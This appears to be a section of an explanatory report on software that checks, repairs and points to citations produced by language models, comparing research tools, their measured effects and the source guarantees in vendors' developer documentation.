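RefChecker missed only one problem but also flagged half of the sound references. False alarms at that rate would be a serious burden in ordinary use, where most references are real. If 10 references in 1,000 had problems and RefChecker performed as it did here, it would catch about 10 of them and flag about 500 sound ones.

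Actual performance may be better, since one misread document could cause many false alarms in such a small test. HalRef is designed for papers in one conference's layout, and HalluCiteChecker searches only three indexes of computing papers and preprints. Even large indexes have gaps, so Zhao and colleagues also had to search Google Scholar. According to *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), false alarms from misread text rarely affect several references in a row, so a run of unmatched references is a stronger warning than a single one.

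Some tools also repair references. *citecheck* (2026) describes one that checks a manuscript against PubMed, Crossref, arXiv and Semantic Scholar and returns corrected references and a list of problems. Repair suits metadata errors but is risky for fabricated references. If a tool replaces an invented reference with the most similar real one, the new reference will pass every lookup, even though the source may not support the claim. *citecheck* describes its tool as intentionally conservative.

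### Before and after a check

Developers of checking tools report large improvements. Rao and Callison-Burch built a tool that fetches publishers' records and had the models revise their references against those records. The share of references with every field correct rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct became wrong.

However, their method looked up each paper by the web address or DOI in the test's own data, which an ordinary user might not have. In another version, where the models had to find the address or DOI themselves, GPT-5's share of fully correct references rose from 46.1% to 69.2% and Claude's from 53.0% to 70.4%, but 4.8% of the fields that had been right became wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch also used their tool to compile many of the correct answers, so both sets of results may overstate how well it works.

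Checks on links produce even larger reductions. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* gave models a tool to test their own links and replace broken ones. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same tool also scored the results, and it could not classify roughly 10% to 20% of the final links.

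The model also has to act on the result of a check. The much smaller GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, in one case for 14 rounds. Software that deletes failed links would avoid this problem. These figures don't show whether the linked pages support the claims, and the audit of research reports described earlier found many unsupported statements cited to working links.

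### What the products promise

The firms' documentation for developers promises different things about sources:

- **OpenAI.** Answers from its web search include links by default. OpenAI lists the web address, title and location of the source as the contents of each citation, but no copied passage. It requires developers to make the links visible and clickable.
- **Google.** Its search feature returns the search queries and the addresses of the sources alongside the answer, according to Rao and Callison-Burch.
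- **Anthropic.** Citations are always on for web search, and each contains the address, the title and up to 150 characters of the source's text, according to the 2025 documentation for Anthropic's *web search tool*. A developer who supplies search results from another system gets citations with the source and title that the developer provided, as Anthropic explains.

Even a copied passage can mislead if it is too short. A 150-character limit could cut off a long sentence before its qualification.

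OpenAI's search may also use a form of pointing. In *Web Search API*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user shows an answer with a raw marker containing a search result's number in place of a link. This suggests that the model writes the marker and software turns it into a link, though a forum post is weak evidence of how the system works.

Anthropic makes the most explicit promise about wording. In May 2026 it guaranteed that citations would contain "valid pointers to the provided documents", which is a promise about where the text comes from. The introduction to the November documentation goes further and describes the copied text as "the exact passages that support each claim". The mechanism ensures that the passages are exact, but whether they support the claim still depends on the model.

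Models can also leave out citations. Anthropic warns developers that a prompt asking only for structured data may produce few or no citations, and that even its recommended prompt does not guarantee one for every value. The same forum user attributed the missing links in OpenAI's answers to a similar request.

### Whether copying concedes the structural view

Pointing could be read as support for the structural view, because software supplies the exact wording instead of token prediction. Prediction can't guarantee an exact quotation. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 0.999, and the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the model will alter about one 50-token sentence in 20. At 0.9999, it will alter about one in 200. Better training can bring the error rate close to zero, but only copying by software makes an altered word impossible.

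One reply is that people check quotations against the source too. A careful journalist copies a sentence electronically or compares it with the book, and nobody concludes from this that journalists can't quote. The comparison shows that the need for checking isn't unique to next-token prediction. It gives weaker support to the view that the cause lies in training, because people check partly because human memory seldom keeps exact wording, which is itself a structural limit.

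Firms would have good reasons to use pointing even if their models copied almost perfectly. A publisher or a court may want certainty, and pointing shows users where each passage came from. It also costs less, since Anthropic doesn't charge for the copied text as output. The feature's existence is therefore weak evidence about why models misquote.

Comparisons of the same model with and without copying software are more informative. In Szeider's test, when Claude wrote references itself from DBLP records, it often left details out but got none wrong. The leading models in the clinical guidelines test also quoted almost perfectly without copying software. These results are evidence against a structural barrier to accurate copying, at least when the texts are short and the instructions explicit.

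However the dispute about copying is resolved, models can still misreport sources, because with pointing or text matching the model still chooses the passage and describes what it means. Westlaw's error about *Robers* was of this kind.
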